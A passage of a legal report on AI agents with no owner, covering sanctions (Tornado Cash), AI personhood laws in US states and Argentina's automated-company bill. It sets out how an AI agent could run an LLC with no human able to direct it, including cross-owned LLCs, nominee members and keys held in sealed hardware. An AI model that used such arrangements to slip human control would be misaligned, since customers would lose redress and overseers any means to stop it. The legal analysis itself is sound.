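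Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash* reported in August 2026 that the judge had set the retrial on those two charges for 26 April 2027. Each charge carries up to 20 years in prison. She had not yet ruled on Storm's request to overturn his conviction. At the hearing on that request, on 9 April 2026, she asked whether creating Tornado Cash was itself a crime. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be. Prosecutors argue that Storm deployed and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers used it.

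Developers who give up control of part of a system may therefore still be held responsible for the parts they continue to run. The case will not settle whether someone is responsible for an agent they release, earn nothing from and never touch again.

### How far the ruling reaches an AI agent

The pools cost their developers nothing to keep running, because users pay a network fee for each transaction. A large AI model has to run on a machine that somebody owns, and the owner can switch it off or deny everyone else access to it. Each running copy of an agent therefore passes the Fifth Circuit's test, since somebody could own it even if nobody does. If an agent kept its payment rules in an unchangeable smart contract, only those rules would resemble the pools.

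Published weights are a closer match, because once people have downloaded a model, nobody can stop all of them from using it. A sanctions order against a published model as a whole could face the *Van Loon* problem, while an order against a specific copy on a specific server probably would not. Copyright complicates the comparison because Willett treated copyrights as ownable even though they are intangible, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all.

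The money an agent holds is clearly something people can own, but American sanctions also require a foreign person to have an interest in it. If an agent earned its own coins and nobody owns the agent, a court might find that the coins are property but that no foreign person has an interest in them. OFAC could try to list the agent as an entity, but its regulations define an entity as a partnership, corporation, group or other organisation, and a single program does not obviously fit. The Fifth Circuit left both points undecided, so an ownerless agent might escape sanctions on them, though it would probably lose on the question the court did decide, which was what counts as property.

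This is frustrating for a government, because sanctions would hurt an agent far more than they hurt the pools. The pools kept working after Americans had to stop using them, but an agent that could no longer buy servers from any American company would have to find other suppliers.

The court's remarks about contracts could also leave an agent's customers worse off. If an agent has no operator and is not a legal person, a customer who pays it may have no contract with anyone, for the same reason that a user of the pools had none. Selling through a company would avoid this, because the company would be the other party to the contract. An agent's work might not count as a service either under Willett's definition, because it involves no human effort once the agent is running.

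All this applies *Van Loon* by analogy. The ruling interprets American sanctions law, and federal courts outside Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi do not have to follow it.

### Whether agents strain the division between persons and objects

Alexander and colleagues think that cases about AI will become harder to decide if the law keeps treating every AI system as an object. They argue that the division between persons and objects works best when people control the objects and can predict their behavior. AI agents already act in ways nobody predicted. They accept that courts may be able to manage today's disputes over copyright and liability within the existing division, but they expect harder disputes later, when people may want to marry a companion robot, leave it an inheritance or emancipate it.

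Alexander and Simon want the law to be coherent, meaning that its rules should make sense together and not contradict one another. Legal philosophers who disagree about much else, including Ronald Dworkin, H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, all regard coherence as essential to good law. If one court treated a robot as a possession and another let it inherit a house, people could not tell which rule to follow. With Pinard, Alexander and Simon propose treating some suitably advanced and distinct AI systems as persons.

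*Van Loon* gives this argument limited support. The judges faced software that was not property, a contract or a service, and the sanctions statute did not cover it. But the pools are simple programs that act only when a user sends them a deposit or a password. The difficulty arose because nobody controlled them, and they had no intelligence or purposes that might make them seem like persons. Congress could solve that problem by giving the Treasury power over software that nobody owns.

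### Applying the tools to the example agent

In the example, the agent's servers are in country B, its company is in country A, and the customers who lost $10 million are in country C. The courts of C can hear the customers' claims, but they cannot seize anything unless some of the agent's assets are in C.

| Asset | Who could take hold of it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in B | A court or the police in B | They belong to the hosts and are worth little |
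| The agent's weights and stored state | Whoever controls the servers | Copies may exist elsewhere, and sealed hardware may hide the state |
| Coins in the agent's wallet | The issuer, if they are dollar-backed; otherwise nobody without the key | Switching off the machine may destroy the only key |
| Assets of the company in A | A court in A, through an ordinary claim against the company | The company may own almost nothing |
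| The vanished maker's rights in the agent | The state or a liquidator, depending on where the maker was registered | Legal title does not provide the key |

The customers should probably start with the company, because they can bring a claim against it under existing law. They would have to show that the company sold them the service or was otherwise responsible for its failure. Forfeiture is unlikely to help them, since a service can fail without anyone committing a crime.

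The coins may be the only asset worth $10 million, and the customers and the authorities in B may want different things. The authorities may want to shut the servers down at once, which could put the coins out of reach forever. A court in B could instead appoint a receiver, a person who looks after disputed assets, to keep paying for the servers while the court decides who has a claim. The receiver could keep the servers running and disconnect them from the network, but could not make a payment without the agent's signature.

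## Giving or refusing legal status to an AI

The law has gaps when an AI agent has no owner. The coins in the agent's wallet may belong to nobody, and its customers may have no contract with anyone. A legislature could fill some of these gaps by making the agent a legal person. The European Parliament asked for a study of that idea in 2017, and four American states have since passed laws meant to rule it out. Legislatures can grant legal personhood in parts, which have very different consequences, but people on both sides often treat it as one status that an AI either has or lacks.

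### What legal personhood contains

In 1909, the American jurist John Chipman Gray defined a legal person as anything that has legal rights or duties. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) calls this the orthodox theory.

In *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), the legal philosopher Visa Kurki pointed out that the definition gives a wrong answer under either of two views scholars hold about what rights protect. If rights protect choices, a newborn baby has none, yet the law treats babies as persons. If rights protect interests, a dog has some, because the law punishes cruelty to dogs, yet American courts have consistently refused to call animals persons.

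Kurki's alternative is the bundle theory, in which personhood is a collection of separate legal features. Some are passive, such as protection of life and liberty, the ability to own property, and not being property. Others are active, such as the power to make contracts and liability for crimes. No single feature is necessary or sufficient for personhood. Babies have most of the passive features but almost none of the active ones. Enslaved people in the United States had legal duties without the protections. In 1859 Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman named Amy was a "person" under a law against stealing mail, although she remained her owner's property.

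A law that made an AI liable for damage would therefore not automatically give it a right to exist. Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, had already separated questions of this kind in a 1992 article, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*. He first asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages property for others. One objection was that an AI could not compensate anyone for its mistakes, and Solum answered that it could be insured. He then asked whether an AI could claim constitutional rights for its own sake. He thought the objections that an AI would lack a soul, consciousness or free will did not settle the matter in advance. He saw good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved like one and the processes behind its behaviour resembled those of a human mind.

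A legislature could give an AI any of three kinds of status.

| Kind of grant | What the AI would get | Closest existing case | Does it depend on consciousness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited commercial capacity | Power to own a fund, make contracts and face lawsuits over them | A company | No |
| Protections held through a human guardian | Property or interests that a named person defends in court | A temple deity or a river | No |
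| Natural-type personhood | Protections for its own sake, such as a right to continued existence | A human being | Probably, since its purpose is to protect the holder |

An AI could have limited capacity to do business without being a legal person. Roman slaves were property, but many of them ran businesses with a fund called a *peculium*. People who traded with a slave could generally claim against the master up to the value of that fund. A legislature could set up a similar fund for an AI and treat the AI as an object in every other respect.

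### Temples and rivers

Indian courts have treated Hindu deities as juristic persons since colonial times. A deity can own its temple's land and sue over it, acting through a human manager. In 1925 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for India, wanted an independent person to represent an idol in a family dispute over moving it. In the Ayodhya case of 2019, India's Supreme Court accepted that the deity Ram Lalla was a juristic person. The judges said that the law gives personality to the religious purpose that worshippers want to support. They refused to make the sacred land a second juristic person, partly because that would have defeated everyone else's claims to it.

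New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes of the river. Two people, one nominated by the Crown and one by the tribes, act on its behalf. Members of parliament wanted to settle a historical grievance and protect the river. Legal personhood was a convenient way to do both, and they did not have to decide whether a river is conscious.

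These examples show that a legislature can create a legal person for almost any purpose, but somebody has to act for it and there has to be a way to pay its debts. In March 2017 a court in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons and named officials as their guardians. The state government objected that flood victims might sue, and asked who would pay them. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within months.

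Unlike the guardians of a river, the guardian of an AI agent might need to prevent some of its actions, because the agent can spend money and sign agreements while the guardian is in court. If the agent's keys are in sealed hardware, the guardian could speak for it and still be unable to direct it.

### Electronic persons and a robot citizen

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics by 396 votes to 123. Members worried that victims might be unable to trace damage done by a self-learning robot to a particular person's mistake. They asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study several remedies, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another remedy was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good the damage they cause, a status closest to limited commercial capacity.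 The resolution did not create this status or oblige the Commission to propose it.

More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in April 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction and sensational news reports. They also rejected each legal model the Parliament might use. A robot with the status of a human being would hold human rights, such as a right to dignity or to pay, which could conflict with the rights of people. A robot with the status of a company would need humans to represent and direct it. A trust would ultimately need a human trustee.

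The letter's technical argument has weakened since then, because agents can now carry out long tasks and earn a little money. Its argument about companies is based on how legislatures have usually designed them, but legislatures could choose a different design, as Argentina's government has proposed.

The European Parliament changed its position in October 2020, when it concluded in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed making the operators of AI systems liable instead. This reasoning also applies to an ownerless agent, since somebody built it, but it doesn't help a victim if the builder has disappeared and nobody operates the agent.

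In October 2017, Saudi Arabia appeared to go much further than the European Parliament when it announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. Citizenship would normally imply legal personhood. Liebman reports that the government has never released any document to support the announcement, so it was probably a publicity stunt. There is no public evidence that Sophia gained the power to own property or bring a lawsuit, or that Hanson Robotics lost its right to switch the robot off. Critics pointed out that Saudi women still needed a male guardian's permission to exercise many of their rights.

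### Which American states have refused

Sources differ on the number of American laws against AI personhood. Liebman analyses those of Idaho and Utah. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should* adds North Dakota's. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (September 2026) counts four laws, and bills in 12 states, since 2022. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* counts at least nine states with laws or bills, but lists Tennessee's bill as pending although it had become law in April.

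Legislative records show four state laws on AI personhood. Idaho and Utah forbid personhood for AI, while North Dakota and Tennessee only exclude AI from the definition of "person" in their statutes.

| State | Latest status | What the law or bill does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since 1 July 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | "Person" in state statutes "does not include" AI |
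| Utah | In force since 1 May 2024 | No governmental entity may grant or recognise legal personhood in AI |
| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | "Person" in the state code does not include AI, software or any machine |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in March 2026; not among the enacted laws in September | AI would not receive personhood |
| Ohio | Introduced in 2025; not among the enacted laws in September 2026 | Denies AI personhood, property, company office and liability |

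The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) passed by 50 votes to 17 in the House and 30 to 5 in the Senate. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, acknowledged that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for an animal or a machine, and called the bill "proactive". She told senators that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her. Her first draft refused personhood to "animals", a term that includes human beings, so she returned a week later with a version that said "nonhuman animals" and protected companies.

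That protection would not cover a new type of company designed for AI. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) preserves the status of companies and other entities that state law recognised "prior to July 1, 2022". Courts would probably read this as covering every type of entity that existed before that date, including companies of those types formed later.

The final version of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* is much milder than an early draft. The draft declared an individual's rights superior to those of AI, animals and corporations, and said that none of these could be granted personhood, although a second section was meant to protect existing companies. Lawmakers replaced this with a definition of "person". The definition applies to North Dakota's statutes, but a later statute could define the word differently for its own purposes. A judge might also develop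 a rule outside the statutes that treats an AI as a person. AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans on AI personhood, which seems too strong for North Dakota and Tennessee.

Under Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), a governmental entity, a term that includes courts and the Legislature itself, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI. Legal personhood means the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other legal person, so the ban covers company-like status as well as human-like status. A future Utah legislature could still repeal the law by an ordinary vote.

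Utah's bill lists AI among 11 categories that cannot be given legal personhood, along with weather and "an astronomical object". Its sponsor, Representative Walt Brooks, told a committee that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon, citing a river in Brazil, an elephant in New York and dairy cows. According to the Regulatory Review, bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's categories. Washington's bill followed a vote in the city of Everett to give a river legal rights. In these states, AI was often a minor part of a dispute about nature.

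Tennessee's law deals only with machines. The House voted 93 to 2 for the bill, and it was enacted as Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The bill's sponsors also wanted to exclude machines from the terms "life" and "natural persons", but the summary of the enacted law mentions only "person".

Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2. The latest action recorded in LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) is a listing for floor debate on 21 April. Oklahoma's regular session must end in May, so the bill has probably lapsed.

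### What Ohio's bill would do

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the most detailed of these proposals. It declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and bars the law from considering them conscious or self-aware. It defines AI to include any software that can simulate human-like learning or problem solving. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*, Cory Scott of Cleveland State University said this would include spellcheck and satellite navigation. The sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, promised to tighten the definition.

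An AI could not marry a person or another AI. This clause has a practical purpose, because one spouse can make medical and financial decisions for the other. An AI also could not serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any appointment would be void. The four enacted laws don't contain this rule about companies, so they leave open whether a company, itself a legal person, can have an AI in charge.

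The property clause prevents AI systems from owning land, bank accounts, intellectual property or digital assets. The bill attributes anything an AI generates or manages to "the person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating it. If an Ohio shopkeeper's AI agent earned $5,000 in cryptocurrency, the money would belong to the shopkeeper, unless someone else, such as the developer, counted as the person responsible.

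Under the bill, responsibility for harm falls on the owner or user "who directed or employed the AI". Developers and manufacturers may also be liable if a defect in the system caused the harm. The bill defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates a system, or otherwise exercises authority over it, which is much broader than ownership in property law. Any attempt to hold an AI itself liable is void. A company cannot avoid liability by labelling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained".

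The clauses on corporate groups are less clear. A parent company would normally not be liable for its subsidiary's breaches unless the claimant could show, for instance, that the subsidiary was deliberately underfunded. The next clause bars the use of corporate exemptions from liability to evade responsibility for direct harm. Courts would have to work out how these two rules fit together.

TechNet, a trade group whose members include several large AI firms, called the liability provisions "an existential risk" for developers and said that product liability law already covers defective designs. Scott disagreed that existing law covers them, because courts generally do not treat software as a product under that law. But he wanted to exempt open-source developers, who might not be able to afford the cost.

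### The arguments over these laws

Sponsors most often say they want to keep people accountable. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), Representative Cody Maynard says his bill would stop anyone from using AI to "avoid accountability under our laws". Claggett wants Ohio's courts to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, told SAN that if a program became a legal person, the people who built it might argue that they were not responsible for what it did.

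This worry is reasonable if a grant of personhood is badly designed, but a better-designed one could make an AI liable in addition to its developer, just as an injured customer can sometimes sue both a company and its director. The refusals are also a limited remedy, because the four enacted laws, unlike Ohio's bill, don't assign liability to anybody. At most, they stop a company from blaming its AI as a separate legal person, an argument that the Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v Air Canada* rejected without such a law.

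AI Frontiers makes the opposite argument about accountability. When an advanced agent causes harm and no human is at fault, victims might be better off if the agent could own assets and lose them in court. This argument is weak for an agent with no assets. To own assets, an agent would need limited commercial capacity. Idaho and Utah appear to refuse this along with every other kind of status, while the definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee leave room for a later statute to grant it.

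The sponsors of Tennessee's law were also concerned about children. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions deaths linked to AI companions, AI systems appointed as chief executives, and a candidate in Wyoming who wanted an AI to govern. The deaths are the most serious of these concerns, but the law does the least about them, because a chatbot can harm a lonely teenager whether or not state law defines it as a person. Rules on how companion chatbots behave would be more useful, such as the requirement in the GUARD Act, a bill before the US Senate, that they regularly disclose that they are not human.

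Some sponsors of these bills have religious reasons. Claggett says that only humans are made in the image of God, and that an AI will "forever and always be non-sentient". Maynard says that rights come from the Creator and that machines must never be given the status of the people they serve. For someone who believes this, better AI would not change the answer, which may explain why the bills make no provision for new evidence. The belief is a reason to refuse natural-type personhood, but it is less relevant to commercial capacity, since the same states give that to companies without regarding them as made in God's image.

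Other motives had little to do with AI. North Dakota's sponsor, Cole Christensen, said he was responding to groups such as the World Economic Forum, which he accused of wanting to "phase out Congress", according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*.

Critics say that refusing legal personhood to AI is inconsistent with how states treat other entities. During Idaho's debate, Senator Michelle Stennett asked why the state should recognise corporations as persons and refuse everything else that is not human. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho and Utah have also adopted laws treating embryos as people, and asks why an embryo's potential counts if an AI's does not. A supporter could reply that an embryo is human and a corporation is a group of humans, so both have a connection to humanity that an AI lacks. That reply is coherent,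 but it is a moral view about who should count and doesn't follow from the legal meaning of a person.

A more serious objection is that legislators cannot settle a scientific question by voting on it. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. It adds that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. The objection applies to the bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin, which declare that AI is not sentient or conscious, but not to the laws of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, which do not mention consciousness, nor apparently to Tennessee's.

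The Ohio bill would declare AI nonsentient for all legal purposes, which goes further than refusing it personhood. This is true even if, as the bill's defenders could say, the declaration is only a legal label and makes no scientific claim. American law protects animals from cruelty because they can suffer, though it doesn't make them persons. Ohio lawmakers who later wanted to give AI systems similar protection would first have to undo the declaration.

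None of these laws or bills has an expiry date or requires a review. The Regulatory Review suggests Oklahoma could have asked legislators to renew its ban after ten years, or to review it if the National Academies, the main American scientific advisory body, reported a material change in what is known about AI minds. It compares the bans to a 1996 restriction on federal money for gun-control advocacy, after which funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 per cent. The comparison is weak because the AI laws do not cover research funding.

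A legislature can repeal its own statute, so the bans are less permanent than critics suggest. But repeal takes a majority that cares enough to act, whereas an expiry date would make legislators decide again whether to keep the ban. Until they are repealed, the bans in Idaho and Utah stop judges from recognizing an AI as a legal person. Some people will see that as an advantage, since American courts have repeatedly told campaigners for animal personhood to take their case to the legislature. Liebman thinks the poor quality of the debates in Idaho and Utah is a reason for courts to stop deferring to legislatures on personhood.

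The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, sued in January 2025 to overturn Utah's law. The group argues that the Legislature took from the courts a decision that the state constitution leaves to them (Davis, *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*). The State of Utah (2025) replied that the plaintiffs had no standing and were asking a court to make policy. The case was still pending in 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. A victory for the group would restore the courts' power to consider the question but would not make any AI a person.

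### An agent with no owner in the state

Suppose country C, where the example agent's customers lost $10 million, had a law like Idaho's. The customers still could not sue the agent as a legal person, but they could sue the company in A, as before. The law would not stop the servers in B or identify anyone who controls them. It would prevent a court from treating the agent as the owner of its coins, but it would not establish who does own them.

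A law like Ohio's would try to attribute the coins to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating the agent. The obvious candidate is the maker, but it no longer exists. The customers might argue that the hosts in B operate the agent because they run the machines it uses. The hosts would reply that they only rent out computers, and might even argue that the customers were users who "employed the AI", which on a literal reading would make the customers responsible for their own losses.

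Ohio's ban on holding an AI liable could also hinder a useful reform that would let victims sue an ownerless agent, as sailors can sue a ship, and take payment from its wallet. Defendants would probably argue that such a claim tries to hold the AI liable and is therefore void. The better reply is that suing a thing does not treat it as responsible. Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by adding an exception to the ban, or by having a receiver take over the assets of an agent with no identifiable owner.

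These laws also bind only the state that passes them. Utah's refusal to "recognize" an AI as a person might matter if another jurisdiction had made it one, although whether a state has to accept a foreign legal person is a separate question. In the example, country A has not made the AI a legal person. The legal person there is an ordinary company that the agent manages, and none of the four enacted laws takes away a company's status because an AI runs it. Linda Halsey argued in the *Idaho Law Review* in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban because the state refuses personhood to an AI while recognising companies that operate through one.

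## Companies with no human behind them

An AI agent doesn't need its own legal status to own money or sign contracts if it can act through a company. The law already treats the company as a legal person, so the agent only has to decide what the company does. A company normally has human owners, who put in money and share the profits, and human managers, who run the business. Software can already do much of a manager's work while a human manager remains formally responsible. It is less clear whether a company can continue to exist once it has no human owners or managers.

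### Bayern's memberless company

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law already allows a company with no human behind it. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners, called members, normally do not have to pay its debts. An ordinary American corporation has a board of directors, and Delaware, where many large companies register, requires every director to be human. LLC law lets the members replace the board with almost any arrangement they put in writing.

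Suppose a programmer wants to put her AI agent in charge of a company. On Bayern's account, she would take four steps:

1. She files a short form with a state registry and becomes the only member of a new LLC.
2. She adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that sets out how the LLC makes decisions. The registry does not normally see it.
3. In that agreement, she binds the LLC to act as the agent's output directs, for example by paying any supplier the agent selects.
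4. She withdraws as a member, having written into the agreement that the LLC will continue without her.

The agent doesn't need legal capacity, because it never becomes a party to the agreement. Its output works like the inflation index in a lease, where the landlord and tenant agree that the rent will follow the index. The clause in Ohio's bill that voids the appointment of an AI as a manager might not cover this arrangement, because nobody appoints the agent to anything. After the fourth step, the LLC could still own a bank account, rent servers and bring lawsuits, but no human would have the right to tell it what to do.

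The fourth step is the most doubtful. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the founder can change in the operating agreement, and it is not on the act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer who writes about AI, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the statutes dissolve a company without members, so the arrangement fails once the founder is gone.

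A court would probably side with Scherer. An operating agreement is an agreement among the members, and a judge might doubt that it can survive when there are none. Delaware's statute lets the agreement extend the 90-day period, but the period is meant to give someone, such as the last member's heir, time to join the company. A judge would probably see a thousand-year extension as an evasion. Still, Bayern's reading fits the wording of the uniform act, and no court appears to have ruled on a company set up this way.

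A careful founder could avoid the dispute by forming two LLCs, making each the only member of the other, and then leaving both. Each would have a member on paper, so the 90-day period without members would never begin. A court might treat the pair as a sham, but only if somebody noticed and sued. The founder could also pay an acquaintance to remain a member in name and do nothing. A rule against memberless companies would not cover either arrangement. Britain instead requires every company to have at least one human director, but that person might also do nothing.

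### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted Bayern's argument but thought its consequences were dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he predicted that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities. An algorithm can't be imprisoned for running a criminal business, as a person can. It can also trade under the company's name, so customers and suppliers may never learn that no human controls the company.

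LoPucki doubted that governments could prevent algorithms from controlling companies. He argued that algorithms can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that a company can quickly move its registration if one government bans this. Some governments also compete for registration fees, which gives them a reason not to ban it. He added that governments, especially in the United States, don't know who controls the companies they register.

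The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report the people who own or control them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. An American registry may therefore have no record of who, if anyone, owns or controls an LLC.

LoPucki's prediction about crime is less convincing than his point about identity. A company has a public record and an address where claimants can serve a lawsuit, and a criminal agent with a cryptocurrency wallet needs neither. Registration is more useful to an agent running a lawful business that needs a bank account, a contract with a large cloud provider, or a way to invoice customers. The first companies with no human behind them may therefore be ordinary businesses whose failures leave customers with nobody to pursue.

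His warning also doesn't depend on Bayern being right about memberless companies. An algorithm can control a company with a passive human owner just as fully as one with no owner. But if there is an owner, a court can order that person to remove the algorithm.

### What the DAO laws require of people

Wyoming and the Marshall Islands have company laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Both let software run much of a DAO, but neither lets a DAO operate without any people.

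Wyoming's 2021 law lets a DAO register as a special type of LLC. Somebody has to sign and file the documents, which must identify the smart contracts that manage the DAO. The DAO must have at least one member, though that member can be another company. It must also have a registered agent, a person or firm in Wyoming that receives legal papers on its behalf.

Wyoming also requires that those smart contracts be updatable, a condition the Tornado Cash pools could not have met because nobody can change them. The requirement doesn't guarantee that a human can make the updates, since an AI agent might hold the only key. The 2021 law also dissolves a DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. This provision would remove abandoned organisations, but an agent that trades every day would never trigger it.

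Since July 2024 Wyoming has offered another legal form for non-profit DAOs with at least 100 members. One person can open 100 cryptocurrency wallets in an afternoon, so this minimum would protect the public only if somebody checked that different people held the wallets.

The Marshall Islands, a small Pacific state, passed its own DAO law in 2022. A DAO there also registers as an LLC and appoints a local registered agent. It has to disclose more about the people involved, including the identity of large holders of voting rights, with a threshold of 25 per cent. If an AI agent held most of the votes through its own wallet, there would be no human to name. If the votes were spread among thousands of small holders, there might be no holder who reached the threshold.

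Both laws therefore ensure that somebody can deliver a lawsuit to the organisation, but they do less to ensure that its software can be stopped, because the registered agent who receives the lawsuit has no power over the smart contracts.

### The text of Argentina's bill

Argentina's government has proposed going further, with a type of company designed for AI from the start. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that existing Argentine law requires every company to have people behind it. The partners must be identified people or companies represented by people, and most types of company need at least two partners.

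On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent the Senate a bill to replace the General Companies Law. Article 14 creates the automated company, or *sociedad automatizada*. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* describes it as a company that can do business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents. It would need no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. If its systems harmed somebody, the company would pay from its own assets.

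The original bill probably required a human legal representative but let AI make the company's decisions. According to iProfesional, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the text allowed AI agents to fill a company's board instead of humans. Infobae reports that civil society organisations complained in a letter that the company would have "only a nominal legal representative" and no documented human supervision. These accounts can both be right, because a representative signs contracts and appears in court, while a board decides what the company will do.

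Milei has promoted the idea as a "non-human corporation", and he and the historian Yuval Noah Harari have argued about how anyone could punish one. The phrase overstates article 14, under which the company would be the legal person, with its own rights, debts and assets, and the AI would remain an object. By definition, the company would not need workers, but it would still need shareholders. An Argentine automated company could therefore have human owners, a human signatory and a board of AI agents, whereas Bayern's LLC has no human in any role.

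Under limited liability, shareholders in an ordinary company do not usually pay its debts, but claimants can sometimes sue its directors for their own negligence or fraud. If AI agents make up the board, there are no directors with money of their own, so claimants are left with the company's assets. The human signatory might also be liable in some cases, though a person who never took part in a decision has an obvious defence.

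Article 102 of the bill would let companies use AI to carry out operations and take part in administrative decisions. The organisations that wrote the letter wanted this article rewritten even if the Senate deleted article 14, which suggests that article 102 would also apply to ordinary companies. Their version would require human authorisation and a written record before AI took any significant action for a company.

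Articles 258 to 265 cover DAOs and ask for much more human involvement:

- Article 260 requires the administrators to be human beings and their election and removal to appear in the public registry.
- Article 261 requires the founding document to name a promoter, the person who sets up the DAO. It must also explain how the software prevents unidentified people from acquiring tokens.
- Article 263 allows digital accounts if the public can verify them and somebody can later reconstruct what the DAO owned at any moment.
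- Article 265 dissolves a DAO if its main program can never run again, if the members permanently lose access to it through no fault of their own, or if somebody changes the program so that it no longer identifies them.

The promoter shares liability for the DAO's obligations until the DAO is properly registered. After that, the DAO uses its own assets to pay for harm, including harm from faults in its software. The administrators are liable for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers or breaches of the law. Authorities can ask how the technology works, but they need a court order to see parts that are trade secrets or intellectual property.

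One bill would require human administrators for a DAO but apparently allow AI agents on the board of an automated company. This is odd because a DAO's members can at least vote, and it already has people with a financial interest in watching the software, while an automated company with one distant shareholder might have nobody watching.

The rule on lost access is one of the most useful in the bill because it gives a legal reason to wind up an organisation that people have lost control of but nobody has closed. It may not cover an agent that created its own keys in sealed hardware, since the members never had access in the first place. Senators could fix this by extending the rule to any DAO or automated company that no human can access, whatever the reason.

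### The Senate hearings

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He said there was no reason to think companies of this type would be less safe than others, as Ybarra (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. According to the organisations' letter, he also called the plan an "experiment" and acknowledged that it had no comparable precedent in Argentine company law.

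These statements are hard to reconcile. If no company like this has existed in Argentina, the government has no record to judge whether such companies are safe. An experiment could still be worthwhile if the government limited the losses, for example by restricting the number of companies or requiring insurance. The letter, written by opponents of the bill who wanted the articles removed, says that somebody presented 17 minimum conditions for a workable automated company at that first meeting and that the government rejected all of them.

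Legal specialists focused on responsibility. *Noticias del día* (2026), a bulletin from the legal newspaper Diario Judicial, had already described the most delicate issue as how to attribute intention, liability and proof when a business has no human operators. Infobae reports that the letter cites specialists including Judge María Eugenia Boquín and the prosecutor Jorge Flores. They warned that nobody can attribute civil or criminal liability to a system without an identifiable person behind each relevant decision.

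That warning is strongest for crimes that require knowledge or intent, but it is overstated for civil claims. A customer can already sue a company over a faulty product without knowing which employee made the mistake, and the original bill would have let victims claim against an automated company's assets. Victims would need an identifiable person mainly if those assets ran out.

The Argentine Industrial Union, the country's main manufacturers' association, asked the Senate to withdraw the articles on both automated companies and DAOs. So did Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the Inspección General de Justicia, which registers companies in Buenos Aires. Even Emiliano Kargieman, who supports autonomous companies, told the committee that they need more regulation than traditional corporations. The letter's signatories point out that the articles would regulate them less.

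According to iProfesional's summary, the University of Buenos Aires researchers argued that current methods cannot guarantee that an AI system will follow its objectives or rules in every situation, especially one its developers did not foresee. One system can also run as many copies at once, which makes it harder to apply controls designed for human managers. The researchers also worried that the people who fund and configure an automated company may spend less on supervising it if they are too far removed from the consequences.

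The owner of an automated company can lose only what is in the company, and so has little financial reason to prevent larger losses. Suppose the company has assets of $200,000 and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of $10 million. Monitoring that prevented the loss would be worth $100,000 a year to society. If it cost $50,000 a year, the owner would probably not pay for it, because it would save them an expected $2,000. The same is true of any company with few assets, but human directors may also be careful because they fear a personal lawsuit, a reason that AI agents on a board do not have.

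### Bullrich's promise and the organisations' letter

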